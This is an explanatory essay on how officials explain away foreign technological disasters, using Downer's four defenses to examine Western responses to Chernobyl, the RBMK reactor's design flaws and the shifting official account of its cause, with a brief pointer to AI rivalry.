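# How countries explain away technological disasters abroad, from Chernobyl and Fukushima to AI

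## What does it mean to disown a foreign disaster?

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Ukraine, then part of the Soviet Union, and the wind spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Western countries ran hundreds of reactors, and their officials had to say whether the same thing could happen at home. Many called it "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident" (quoted in Downer, 2013, *Disowning Fukushima*). John Downer, who studies how experts judge the safety of dangerous technologies, noticed nuclear authorities making a similar case after Japan's Fukushima accident in 2011.

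Disowning a disaster means arguing that it is weak evidence, or none at all, about the safety of one's own technology. Downer uses the word a little more narrowly, for how risk experts defend their calculations after an accident seems to have proved them wrong. But governments, companies and newspapers defend whole industries in the same way, and when the accident happened abroad, they can also argue that conditions are different at home. The issue has come up again with artificial intelligence. The two leading countries, the United States and China, are rivals, and each could blame a disaster on the other's recklessness.

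Disowning a disaster differs from lying about it. Soviet officials lied in 1986 when they denied the Chernobyl accident while organizing mass evacuations. Tobacco companies lied when they publicly disputed a link between smoking and lung cancer that they privately accepted. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) compares the tobacco case with nuclear engineering. Downer thinks the two are mostly unalike, because close study of nuclear experts tends to show people as earnest as their critics. The experts work from partial data, depend on results from specialties they barely know, and usually read the evidence in ways that suit their interests. Downer allows for exceptions, such as the US officials who dismissed any danger to Tokyo in 2011 by citing a computer model that could not simulate anything more than 50 miles away.

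A country that says its own technology is different is sometimes right. The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry off the heat, and nobody outside the Soviet Union operated one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that only seven RBMKs remain, all in Russia and all with safety upgrades, and warns against relying too heavily on the 1986 accident when thinking about nuclear safety today. *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, goes further. It calls the accident "of little relevance" to the industry outside the old Eastern Bloc because the design was unique, though it credits the accident with major changes in safety culture. An opinion piece in the American magazine Reason (2026) goes further still and concludes, in the words of its title, that *Chernobyl Wasn't a Nuclear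 Disaster—It Was a Communist Disaster*.

All three start from much the same true facts about the reactor but differ in how much they conclude from them, and the mistake is usually in that step. Every large technical system is unique in some respect, as Downer observes, so anyone who looks for a difference after an accident will find one. Treating the foreign system as different is justified when the difference explains why the accident happened, or why it got so bad, and when somebody has also checked what the two systems have in common.

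### How a reactor fails

Most power reactors are light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the fuel and keeps the chain reaction going. As the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a steel vessel holds about 100 tons of uranium in thin metal rods. The uranium atoms split and give off heat, which turns water to steam, and the steam drives a turbine.

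Operators can stop the splitting of atoms in a reactor within seconds by pushing in control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep it going. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive, and they keep producing heat as they decay, at first a few percent of full power and then less over days and months. Chernobyl's reactor made 3,200 megawatts of heat at full power, and three percent of that is nearly 100 megawatts. So somebody has to keep pumping water through a reactor after shutting it down, which normally takes electricity. If the pumps stop for long enough, the water boils away and the fuel heats up to about 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit (2,760 Celsius) and melts, which is called a meltdown.

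Containment is the strong, nearly leak-tight building that surrounds a reactor in case this happens. The NRC's team expected molten fuel to eventually eat through the concrete floor, but only after most of the radioactive material had settled on the walls or been washed out by water sprays. The design basis is the set of events that engineers build a plant to survive and regulators license it against, such as a flood of a given height. A higher flood is "beyond design basis".

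Three accidents come up again and again in arguments about all this.

In March 1979, a light-water reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a stuck valve, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactivity inside.

At Chernobyl, the operators were testing whether a turbine, as it spun down, could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. They had let the reactor become very unstable, and when they tried to shut it down, an unusual feature of the control rods increased the power instead. Explosions tore open the reactor, which had no Western-style containment. Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. The authorities eventually moved about 350,000 people.

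In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators. The chain reaction had already stopped, but decay heat melted the cores of three American-designed light-water reactors. Japan's cabinet discussed whether it might have to evacuate Tokyo.

### How severe accidents came to count as negligible

Officials in the United States worried about meltdowns long before one happened. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a very bad accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million for each year a reactor operated. The commission conceded that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

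Analysts used probabilistic risk assessment to try to calculate that figure. There were no meltdowns to count, so they worked from the failure rates of individual parts. They begin with a mishap, such as a broken cooling pipe, and draw an event tree, which branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. For each system they then draw a fault tree, tracing its failure back to the combinations of stuck valves, failed pumps and human errors that could cause it. Data exist on these smaller failures, so the analysts can multiply their probabilities to estimate the probability of a meltdown.

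An example with invented numbers shows the appeal and the weakness of such calculations. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and two emergency pumps each fail one time in ten. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 100, and the reactor melts once in 100,000 years. But suppose a flood that comes once in 1,000 years knocks out the normal cooling and both pumps together. The reactor then melts at least once in 1,000 years, at least a hundred times as often as calculated. Even careful data on individual pumps would not reveal this risk, so someone has to think of the flood and include it in the calculation.

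The first full-scale use of the method was the NRC's 1975 study, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed it, and his team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The team estimated that with 100 reactors running, an accident that killed 1,000 or more people would happen about once in a million years, as often as a meteor would kill that many people in an American population center. The team gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. It also admitted that it could not prove it had thought of every accident sequence, though it considered a serious omission unlikely.

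These numbers still allowed for meltdowns. At one in 20,000 per reactor per year, a fleet of 100 reactors has a one in 200 chance of a meltdown each year and about an 18 percent chance of at least one in 40 years. Nuclear risk looked tiny because WASH-1400 also found that a typical core melt would kill nobody and do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. Public use of the study tended to blur the difference between the chance of a meltdown and the chance of serious harm. The NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock, writes in a short history, also called *The Reactor Safety Study*, that officials had wanted to prove reactors safe and that the executive summary sounded far more certain than the data allowed. Critics harshly criticized it. An outside review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations indefensible, and the NRC disowned its own summary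 early in 1979. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk, which is roughly what happened there, and the method returned to favor.

By the 2000s, a common figure for severe accidents was one per 100,000 reactor-years, or about one every 230 years across the world's some 440 reactors. Days after the Fukushima accident began, Alexander Glaser wrote in *After the nuclear renaissance* (2011) that "once in one hundred thousand years" had really meant "never", and that regulators often treated anything beyond the design basis as purely hypothetical. As a result, according to Downer, cost comparisons between energy sources left accidents out, and emergency planning was thin.

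Serious meltdowns have been considerably more frequent than predicted. Downer cites estimates of one per 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, a range that depends partly on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. That is about six to fifteen times WASH-1400's core-melt rate, and the gap with the later figure is much larger, though "core melt" and "severe accident" are not quite the same thing. But WASH-1400 covered only American light-water reactors, and the gap shrinks if Chernobyl is left out. The size of the gap therefore depends on which accidents one has already agreed to count.

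### Four defenses

When the official probability of a meltdown is low, any meltdown needs explaining. Either the estimate was wrong or there is some reason not to count the accident against it. There is a respectable case in the philosophy of science for looking for such a reason.

Karl Popper argued that scientists should give up a theory when experience contradicts it. Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine pointed out that no theory can be tested on its own. A prediction follows from the theory together with supporting assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. Downer gives the example of an amateur who measures the boiling point of water as 98 degrees Celsius. The thermometer is almost certainly faulty, and the amateur would be foolish to reject established physics instead.

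Alternatively, the amateur may live on a hill about 600 meters above sea level, where water does boil at 98 degrees. "Things are different up there" is then a correct explanation, and anyone can check it by taking the same thermometer to the beach. Explanations of reactor accidents can rarely be tested so cleanly, because nobody can rerun the accident with a different crew or in a different country.

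In the nuclear case, the theory is that experts can reliably assess a reactor's safety. The supporting assumptions are that they chose the right worst case and understood the design, and that the staff followed the rules. Bad luck is also possible, since a small probability is not zero, but repeated bad luck stops being believable. Downer sorts the ways of defending the theory into four types. Suppose a dam bursts in one country, and officials in another country that also has dams have to comment.

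- The interpretive defense is that the safety assessment did not really fail. "Engineers built that dam for a ten-meter flood, and this one was twelve."
- The relevance defense is that the failed design, regulator or country is too different for its failure to count against others. "Theirs was an old earth dam under a weak inspectorate; ours are concrete."
- The compliance defense is that the system was sound and people broke the rules. "The night shift left the spillway gates shut."
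- The redemption defense is that the fault was real but engineers have found and fixed it. "We have now replaced that type of gate everywhere."

Downer grants that each explanation can contain some truth but argues that none justifies trusting the calculation. Choosing the worst flood a plant must withstand is part of the assessor's job, so calling a flood "beyond design basis" means admitting that part of the assessment was wrong. Somebody still approved the unusual plant, often through a process that other countries share. People break rules in every organization, and no rulebook covers every situation, so an assessment that assumes perfect obedience makes the same kind of mistake as one that misjudges how often earthquakes happen. Fixing a known fault doesn't reveal how many unknown faults remain.

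This argument is persuasive about the calculations but less decisive about the reactors themselves. Someone could reject every official probability and still have good reason to prefer a reactor with a containment building to one without. Downer accepts that learning from accidents makes plants safer, and that assessments might one day become good enough, but he asks how many more accidents that would take. A fair reading of any foreign disaster has to separate whether the home plants are safer from whether anyone knows how safe they are, because an official can be right about the first and wrong about the second.

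The four defenses also differ in whom they blame. The interpretive defense blames nature, such as a twelve-meter flood, or the choice of a worst case, so it doesn't need to blame foreigners. The redemption defense is poorly suited to blaming foreigners, since officials who announce a repair at home are admitting a fault there. The relevance defense needs a line between the failed system and one's own, and a national border is convenient because designs, regulators and working habits often change there. Officials can draw the line by age or model instead, but that groups any old plant of the same model at home with the failed one. The safety researchers Richard Cook and David Woods call dwelling on such contrasts "distancing through differencing".

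The compliance defense blames an accident on a few careless people who broke the rules. Alone, it does not defend plants in other countries, because their operators may be breaking rules too. It needs the added premise that our people follow the rules and theirs do not, which is a relevance defense about a nation. Downer found the two defenses combined in most of the talk of Japanese exceptionalism after Fukushima. The compliance defense can also suit the country where the accident happened. Soviet courts convicted Chernobyl's director and five others, which drew attention away from the reactor's design. A Western official could accept that verdict in full and add only that such people worked in Soviet plants.

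## How did Western governments explain Chernobyl in 1986?

Western officials began explaining Chernobyl before they knew what had happened there. The Soviet government admitted the accident late on Monday 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion, and gave few details. On Tuesday Carl Walske, president of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an American industry group, told reporters, "I don't think it's possible in the United States." *Environmental Groups, Nuclear Industry Joust Over Chernobyl Disaster* (Furlow, 1986), an Associated Press story, noted that the industry and its opponents both conceded they knew little about the accident. Soviet experts did not present their account of the causes until late August, at an International Atomic Energy Agency meeting in Vienna.

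### The United States

Walske's main reason was that American power reactors had containment and the Soviet one did not. President Reagan's spokesman, Larry Speakes, made the same argument to reporters traveling with the president. Both men based the relevance defense on engineering. Ed Davis, the industry's chief lobbyist, preferred to base it on national differences. He said the Soviets had "taken some shortcuts" and that the public would see the contrast between the two systems.

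The American nuclear industry had a lot at stake that week. According to Associated Press reports from the same night, nobody had ordered a new American reactor since 1978, but 27 reactors were still under construction. Congress was working on a bill to extend the industry's accident insurance scheme to future plants, and the administration wanted to pre-approve standard reactor designs. Davis expected Congress to put such measures on hold for a while.

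Ann Bisconti did opinion research for the nuclear industry's publicity body, and her *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2021) describes how it chose its message. Her team had some safety messages ready for testing when news of Chernobyl broke. By her account, they rewrote the messages, put them on nine cards and tested them overnight on 50 people. The two most effective were that containment would hold in an accident at an American-built plant, and that the industry had used the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to improve safety. The second is a redemption defense. It worked because the fault it admitted was seven years old, so the industry could present Three Mile Island as proof that Americans had already learned their lesson.

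People were unmoved by cards citing America's experience with over 100 plants, and they doubted that public scrutiny in a democracy would expose hidden flaws. They seem to have wanted a physical difference between American and Soviet plants, though 50 interviews are too few to establish much. By Bisconti's account, within about a week of the accident the industry was running an advertisement in the Washington Post with a diagram of containment, under the headline "Why what happened at Chernobyl didn't happen at Three Mile Island."

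In a poll that May, 66 percent of Americans recalled hearing or reading about differences between Soviet and American plants. Bisconti found that confidence in the safety of American plants rose after Chernobyl. She gives the campaign some of the credit but wonders whether national pride also played a part, since the space shuttle Challenger had exploded three months earlier and the Soviet Union was still a technological rival. She has an interest in thinking that the campaign worked, but an opponent agreed with her. The environmental writer Donella Meadows (1987) conceded that most Americans had come to believe that an accident like Chernobyl could not happen in the United States. She complained that the industry body had a budget of $17 million, compared with $120,000 for the environmental groups' rebuttal service.

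The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide almost at once whether to keep licensing reactors. It issued a full-power license for Catawba 2, a new reactor in South Carolina, on 15 May, according to its *Environmental Assessment* for the plant. That was 19 days after the explosion and more than three months before the Vienna meeting. The commissioners had voted 4–0. In *Lessons of Chernobyl*, published that autumn, Walske took the vote to mean that they did not intend to delay licenses. He added that the NRC's staff had so far found no reason to change any rule.

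Walske had become more careful by then. He warned that comparing single features, such as graphite against water, could lead to wrong conclusions, and he said the industry had set up a committee to look for lessons it had missed. But he expected that the industry had already learned most of them from Three Mile Island. He wrote that his confidence in American reactors came from "systematic analysis of all possible ways" their safety systems could fail, not from experience of accidents, which were too rare. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment, and nobody in the West had applied it to a Soviet reactor. Chernobyl therefore neither refuted nor supported the American calculations, and it gave no reassurance to people who doubted that analysts could think of every way a reactor could fail.

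In *A Perspective on Chernobyl*, written that September, Milton Levenson of Bechtel, an engineering company that built nuclear plants, took the accident as apparent validation of American research on radioactive releases. Chernobyl had burned for days without containment, yet it seemed to have released less radioactive material than some computer codes predicted for accidents in light-water reactors. Levenson also argued that Soviet and American reactors differed so deeply, in everything from physics to regulation, that the accident "does not challenge the framework of U.S. nuclear safety decisions." Both claims could be true, but he treated the accident as relevant only when it was reassuring, and he did not explain why such deep differences would not also undermine the reassuring comparison.

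#### The NRC's formal review

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a draft of its full review, *Implications of the Accident at Chernobyl for Safety Regulation* (NUREG-1251), in September 1987 and the final version in April 1989. The staff concluded that "no immediate changes are needed" in the rules on the design or operation of commercial reactors. They cited American plants' containment, stricter controls to keep operators from running reactors in unstable conditions, and plans for protecting people nearby. They also noted that American designs generally made the chain reaction slow down when cooling water turned to steam, whereas in Chernobyl's RBMK reactor it sped up.

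Most of these arguments use the relevance defense, which also helped preserve the rule that American utilities had to plan for emergencies within 10 miles of a plant. The Soviets had evacuated people up to 30 kilometers (19 miles) away, and Walske said Chernobyl was complicating some utilities' emergency planning. The staff kept the 10-mile zone, partly because they thought the way Chernobyl released radioactive material was specific to the RBMK.

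The staff still drew some lessons from the accident. They recommended re-examining accidents that begin at low power, as Chernobyl's had, as well as how to fight fires in high radiation and how to protect one reactor's control room from an accident at a neighboring reactor. In a later summary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that it was already working on most of these issues.

The review is least convincing on human behavior. The staff judged American controls on operators adequate "if properly implemented", but they also reported that some plants had not adopted the emergency procedures the NRC had required after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Inspectors had found deficiencies at several plants that had adopted them. Ten years after the accident, the industry had still not fully applied the lesson that its advertisements had presented as learned.

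By contrast, one American blamed the Soviet operators, not the reactor's design. In July 1986 a campaign group, citing the danger of graphite fires, petitioned the NRC for new rules that would have covered research reactors. W. E. Wilson, who helped run the reactor center at Washington State University, objected that the main causes at Chernobyl were human error and broken procedures, "not the presence of graphite in the reactor" (Wilson, 1986). Power companies with containment domes had little need for this compliance defense, but it was more useful to someone whose own kind of reactor might contain graphite.

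### Britain

Blaming the Soviet reactor's graphite would have been awkward for the British government, because nearly all of Britain's power reactors used graphite too, though they were cooled by gas instead of water. The government was also deciding whether to build Sizewell B, the country's first pressurized water reactor, a light-water design developed in the United States.

Walter Marshall had a bigger stake in Sizewell B than almost anyone. According to the Churchill Archives Centre (2025), he coordinated the task force that settled its design, and in 1982 he became chairman of the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state company that would build it. In *National report*, an article for the IAEA's bulletin, Marshall (1986) said that the West had never adopted the RBMK and would probably not have licensed it easily. He thought the accident might not prove very much, given the technical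 differences. He ended by calling public perception the industry's biggest task, almost more important than technical improvement.

Marshall and the British journalist Geoffrey Lean gave conflicting accounts of what the Soviets admitted in Vienna. Lean was in the room when Valery Legasov, the chemist who led the Soviet delegation, spoke for hours about the accident. In *Nuclear complacency, no thanks*, Lean (1996) recalls that during a coffee break Marshall gathered reporters who had not heard the speech and told them that Legasov had blamed a faulty design unique to the Soviet Union, so the accident could not occur elsewhere. Lean says he heard Legasov "unambiguously blame human error, which can happen anywhere". He also recalls Marshall insisting that Britain had nothing to learn.

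Lean was writing ten years later, but others took notes at the time. John Gittus of the UK Atomic Energy Authority summarized the sessions in *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (Gittus, 1986). He reported that the Soviets attributed the accident to design deficiencies, together with operator errors and deliberate flouting of instructions. According to a report in the trade magazine *Nuclear News*, which Wilson attached to his letter, Legasov listed six violations by the operators and said there would have been no accident if any one of the first five had not occurred. He also called the designers' failure to protect the reactor against such people "a tremendous psychological mistake".

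Legasov blamed both the operators and the reactor's design, but Lean passed on only the blame for the operators and Marshall only the blame for the design. The Soviet account put more of the blame on the operators. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) also describes the Soviet report as putting heavy blame on the staff. Marshall's explanation was nearer to what investigators concluded in 1991, when they shifted much of the blame to the design, but he could not have learned that from the speech. He also had a reason to prefer it, because British operators could make mistakes too, and an accident caused by operators would have raised questions about every reactor, including Sizewell B. In private he seems to have been less dismissive of the operators' role. *The Outcome of the Accident*, in Gittus's report, says that he and the head of the Soviet delegation discussed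 a workshop on how operators and machines work together.

Ministers gave both causes but reached Marshall's conclusion. That November, Viscount Davidson told the House of Lords that Chernobyl had resulted from design weaknesses and from staff deliberately ignoring procedures. He said it was "not a measure" of what an accident at a British plant would be, and added, "Even the Russians have said that Chernobyl could not happen outside Russia." An opposition peer asked whether he ruled out a similar accident in Britain through human error. Davidson replied, according to Hansard's *Chernobyl accident causes*, that nobody could sensibly exclude any possibility, but that to the best of his knowledge he did exclude this one. His reason was that British reactors tolerated operators' mistakes and shut themselves down automatically.

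The public inquiry into Sizewell B had finished hearing evidence in 1985, and its inspector was still writing his report when Chernobyl exploded. When asked in May whether the government would review its policy on pressurized water reactors, a minister said it would be wrong to comment before the inquiry reported (Hansard, 1986). The government approved Sizewell B in March 1987. Marshall's account of Vienna may not have influenced that decision, but the relevance defense made it easier to treat evidence gathered before Chernobyl as sufficient, because if the accident had no bearing on this type of reactor, nobody needed to reopen the inquiry.

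### France

France got about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, nearly all of them light-water reactors owned by the state utility, Électricité de France. Pierre Tanguy, the utility's head of nuclear safety, led the engineering discussions in Vienna. He told reporters at the end that the lessons were "specific to the Chernobyl reactor type", though they added to general knowledge of the physics and chemistry of accidents. The Press' *Western experts rule out N-accident* (1986) reported his remarks under a headline that fairly described the mood among the 500 experts there.

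Tanguy, a French safety chief, was less reassuring about operators. Lean quotes him as saying that one of the mistakes at Chernobyl was "the kind of operator error that we all experience in our plants", and that there would have been no accident without it. He could hardly use the compliance defense after saying that. He relied on the reactor type alone, and so did the case for leaving France's large program unchanged.

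The French agriculture ministry also announced on 6 May that France had completely escaped the fallout because of its distance from Chernobyl. The radioactive cloud had arrived about a week earlier, and the state radiation protection service, under Pierre Pellerin, had already reported slightly raised radioactivity, which it called harmless. West Germany was restricting milk and leafy vegetables, but France at first restricted neither. On 12 May the newspaper Libération accused the authorities of a "radioactive lie". French courts later dropped a criminal case against Pellerin.

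The ministry's statement doesn't quite fit any of the four defenses, because the ministry was denying that the accident had affected France at all. The ministry was protecting a decision about food. Its statement was also much easier to check than anything Tanguy said, since anyone with a radiation detector could check it.

### The dissenters

On the day Walske called such an accident impossible, 18 groups, including the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), said that Americans would "live with the risk of a similar accident here" as long as the country ran reactors. They knew as little about Chernobyl as he did, and they too concluded what they already believed, in their case that the country should phase out nuclear power. Their immediate demand was only that Congress and the NRC stop relaxing safety rules.

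Some of the best evidence for that came from the NRC itself. U.S. News & World Report's *Thinking the Unthinkable* (1986) quoted an NRC study that put the chance of a severe accident at 45 percent for 100 reactors over 20 years. That works out to about one accident per 3,300 reactor-years, six times the core-melt rate in the commission's 1975 study. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Complacency on Nuclear Safety* (11 May 1986) used the same figure to argue that the NRC had grown complacent. The commission had rejected improvements that would have halved the risk of a severe accident at Indian Point, near New York City, and had made it harder for its own engineers to require changes at existing plants.

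James Asselstine, an NRC commissioner, said much the same to a congressional subcommittee later that month. He testified that Americans should expect a meltdown within 20 years, and that it might release as much radiation as Chernobyl or more.

A 45 percent chance of a meltdown is compatible with "it can't happen here" if containment works, as it had at Three Mile Island. The American case therefore depended most on containment, and some critics attacked that point. In May two UCS experts, Daniel Ford and Robert Pollard, released government documents from 1972 about pressure-suppression containment, in which a pool of water or a store of ice condenses the steam from an accident so the building can be smaller or weaker. Doroshaw (1986), in *The Exception or the Rule*, counted 49 American reactors with this design. In a memo among the documents, Joseph Hendrie, later chairman of the NRC, wrote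 that reversing the policy of accepting such designs "could well be the end of nuclear power."

Doroshaw, an attorney for a group opposed to the Three Mile Island plant, overstated the case when she called these structures strikingly similar to Chernobyl's. As Levenson pointed out, the Soviet pressure-suppression system enclosed pumps and pipes but not the reactor itself. But she was right that "containment" covered buildings of very different strength. Catawba 2, the reactor licensed that same month, had one of the weaker buildings. Global Energy Monitor's *Catawba nuclear power plant* lists it as having an ice condenser, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has noted that engineers designed ice-condenser buildings to withstand much lower pressures than most others. The three reactors that melted at Fukushima in 2011 had an early General Electric version with a pool of water.

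The NRC no longer insists on a containment building for some new reactors. Edwin Lyman of the UCS describes the change in *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons* (Lyman, 2026). In 2018 the commission agreed that reactors cooled by something other than ordinary water could rely on other features for containment. In March 2026 it approved construction of a reactor in Wyoming that is cooled by liquid sodium and has no containment structure. Lyman considers this reckless. The developers answer that a different type of reactor needs different protection. Walske had allowed for that in 1986, when he wrote that safety features for one design "may not be essential for a reactor of a different type."

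## Was Chernobyl a Soviet accident?

Western officials called Chernobyl a Soviet accident in 1986. The best account of it is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which specialists call INSAG-7 after the agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group. The group attached a longer report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who had moved to the nuclear regulator. Readers can use the two reports to test the officials' claim by checking each difference between Soviet and Western nuclear power in turn.

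### Two flaws in the reactor

The water in a light-water reactor keeps the chain reaction going by slowing down neutrons, which split uranium much more readily when they are slow. If the water boils away, the neutrons stay fast and the chain reaction dies down. In the RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons, and the water's main effect was to absorb some of them. Steam absorbs far fewer, so when the water boiled, the power tended to rise, and the extra heat boiled more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient (a "void" is a steam bubble).

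How dangerous this is depends on a small share of the neutrons, well under one percent, that emerge seconds after the atoms split. Engineers call this share β. A chain reaction that needs these late neutrons to grow does so slowly enough to control. But if the surplus of neutrons from one generation to the next (the reactivity) exceeds β, the reaction can grow without them, and the reactor's power can multiply in a fraction of a second.

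According to INSAG-7, boiling away all the water in an RBMK would change the reactivity by −2β with fresh fuel, which is safe, but by +4β to +5β in a core that had been running for a while. The designers had calculated that the effect would peak at about 2β and then turn negative, so that the reactor would shut itself down. Measurements at working RBMKs from 1973 onward showed that the void coefficient rose well above zero as the fuel aged, partly because plants removed fixed neutron absorbers over time to get more energy out of the fuel.

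The other flaw was in the control rods. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator raised a rod fully, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so lowering the rod from that position first increased the reactivity at the bottom of the core, as graphite replaced the water there. The rods also took 18 seconds to insert fully.

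This mattered little as long as enough other rods were already partly inserted. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. Steinberg's commission found that with the equivalent of seven, an emergency shutdown would add reactivity for its first eight seconds.

### The night of 26 April 1986

The turbine test was overdue. The designers counted on the turbine's momentum to run pumps until the diesel generators started, but reactor 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without this test. Earlier attempts at Chernobyl had failed because the voltage dropped too quickly.

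Operators began lowering the power at 1:06 a.m. on 25 April. That afternoon, with the reactor at half power, the Kiev grid controller asked them to keep supplying electricity, and they did not resume lowering the power until 11:10 p.m. At 12:28 a.m. on 26 April, as they switched from one automatic control system to another, the power fell from about 500 megawatts of heat to 30, less than one percent of full power.

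It is hard to raise a reactor's power from that level because of xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons very strongly. It forms from radioactive iodine that the split atoms leave behind. At high power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms, but after a drop in power it keeps forming and few neutrons are left to destroy it. The operators pulled out control rods to compensate, and by about 1 a.m. they had the reactor at 200 megawatts. The test plan called for 700, but they went ahead with the test.

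The operators then switched on the last two of the eight main pumps, as the plan required. At such low power, and with so much water flowing, the core held almost no steam, and the water entering it was only about 3 degrees Celsius below boiling. A small rise in power would therefore produce a lot of steam. By 1:22:30 the control rods in the core were equivalent to only about eight fully inserted rods.

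At 1:23:04 the operators cut off steam to the turbine and the test began. The commission found no rise in power over the next 36 seconds. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The commission could not establish why, though Steinberg later told Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, that the test was complete and the shift supervisor had ordered the shutdown.

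Most of the rods started down from the top together. Three seconds later, alarms showed the power above 530 megawatts and climbing fast. In the computer models that the commission trusted most, the power rose to at least 30 times its starting level within about seven seconds, mainly in the bottom of the core. Fuel broke up and burst some of the tubes that held it. Water turned to steam throughout the core, which raised the power further because of the reactor's positive void coefficient. The space around the core could withstand the steam from only two burst tubes, out of more than 1,600. The pressure lifted the reactor's lid, tearing open the remaining tubes and jamming the rods about halfway down.

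The IAEA's advisers were a little less certain than the commission. They wrote that the rods had probably been decisive, but that nobody knew for sure what had started the surge, since the slowing pumps may also have let more steam form. They added that the exact trigger hardly mattered, because several of the reactor's weaknesses could have caused much the same accident.

### How the official cause moved

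In September 1986 the same advisory group had reached a different conclusion. Its first report, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, relied on what Soviet experts had presented in Vienna. The group described the positive void coefficient but concluded that "errors and violations of procedures were the major factors". It also warned that such a hurried report was unlikely to be right in every detail, and several of the details it got wrong had made the operators look more at fault.

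| What INSAG-1 held in 1986 | What investigators found by 1992 |
|---|---|
| Safety rules forbade running for long below 700 megawatts. | No such rule existed, though it should have. |
| An operator's mistake caused the fall to 30 megawatts. | The cause is unknown. |
| A printout warned the operators that too few rods were in the core, and they ignored it. | They probably did not know the figure. Technicians worked it out after the accident. |
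| The operators blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor. | Procedures required them to block it at low power, and it might have destroyed the reactor sooner. |
| The operators ran the reactor with too few rods in the core. | They did, but nobody had told them that this could make the shutdown system dangerous. |

The designers had known about the rods. Physicists discovered the effect in late 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and, according to Steinberg's commission, reactor 4 at Chernobyl. In 1984 the chief designer's institute wrote to the other RBMK plants that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. The limit never entered the operating rules, and nobody changed the rods. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had already shown how unstable an RBMK could be, and a government commission had called for a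 faster shutdown system in response. Officials blamed that accident on a badly made fuel tube, and Chernobyl's staff never learned the real cause.

Soviet experts also worked out the cause of the 1986 accident quickly. On 1 May a reliability specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, which had scientific responsibility for the RBMK, wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, blaming the reactor's design rather than the staff. The institute then compared 13 possible explanations with the instrument records, and only the one involving the control rods fitted. But in June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a government scientific council that, according to the commission, blamed the accident entirely on the staff. The country's leaders seem to have known that the staff were not solely to blame. Steinberg says that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, severely criticized the designers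 that same month. He can only assume that the ministry behind the reactor then persuaded the government to give foreigners a different explanation.

INSAG-7 still criticized the operators, calling their critical decisions "most ill judged". Its harshest criticism was that they changed the test on the spot while the reactor was in an unplanned state. They had pulled out so many control rods that even well-designed rods would have struggled to stop the reactor. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and went to prison for it, argued until his death that INSAG-7 was still wrong and that the reactor should never have received a license. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the changes Soviet engineers made to the other RBMKs support much of his case.

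### Who gained from each explanation

Andronik Petrosyants, who headed the Soviet atomic energy committee, blamed "gross violations of operating regulations by the workers", Time's *Soviet Union Anatomy of a Catastrophe* reported. If the workers were at fault, the government could punish them and keep running its other RBMKs, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. RBMKs supplied more than half of the country's nuclear electricity, John Ahearne, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote in an article for Resources for the Future, a research institute. The Soviet Union could not easily burn oil instead, because oil exports earned 60 percent of its hard currency.

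Western officials wanted to protect their own reactors, so they used the relevance defense and blamed the RBMK. Many also repeated the Soviet story about the operators, which did little to weaken their case as long as the reactor type remained the main point. Both sides could therefore leave Vienna satisfied. Foreign experts had some reason to doubt the Soviet account, and Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest publicly that the control rods had made the accident worse. But their industries had no pressing reason to clear the Soviet operators.

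The Soviet government was fixing the reactor's design at home while telling other countries that the staff were to blame. Less than six weeks after the explosion, it announced measures that included adding fixed absorbers and doubling the minimum number of rods in the core to 30. Engineers later redesigned the rods and added 24 fast ones that could counteract the loss of cooling water within 2.5 seconds. Steinberg's commission observed that the government would hardly have needed these changes if it had believed its own explanation.

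### Which differences were real?

The most important Western claim, that a light-water power reactor cannot run away by losing its water as Chernobyl's did, is correct. Other causes can still produce a power surge. INSAG-1 listed three earlier power-surge accidents, all in North America. One destroyed SL-1, a small experimental light-water reactor in Idaho, in 1961 after an operator pulled a control rod too far out. Commercial plants have much stronger protection against such an accident. Their greater danger is decay heat, which can melt a core without a runaway, as had already happened at Three Mile Island.

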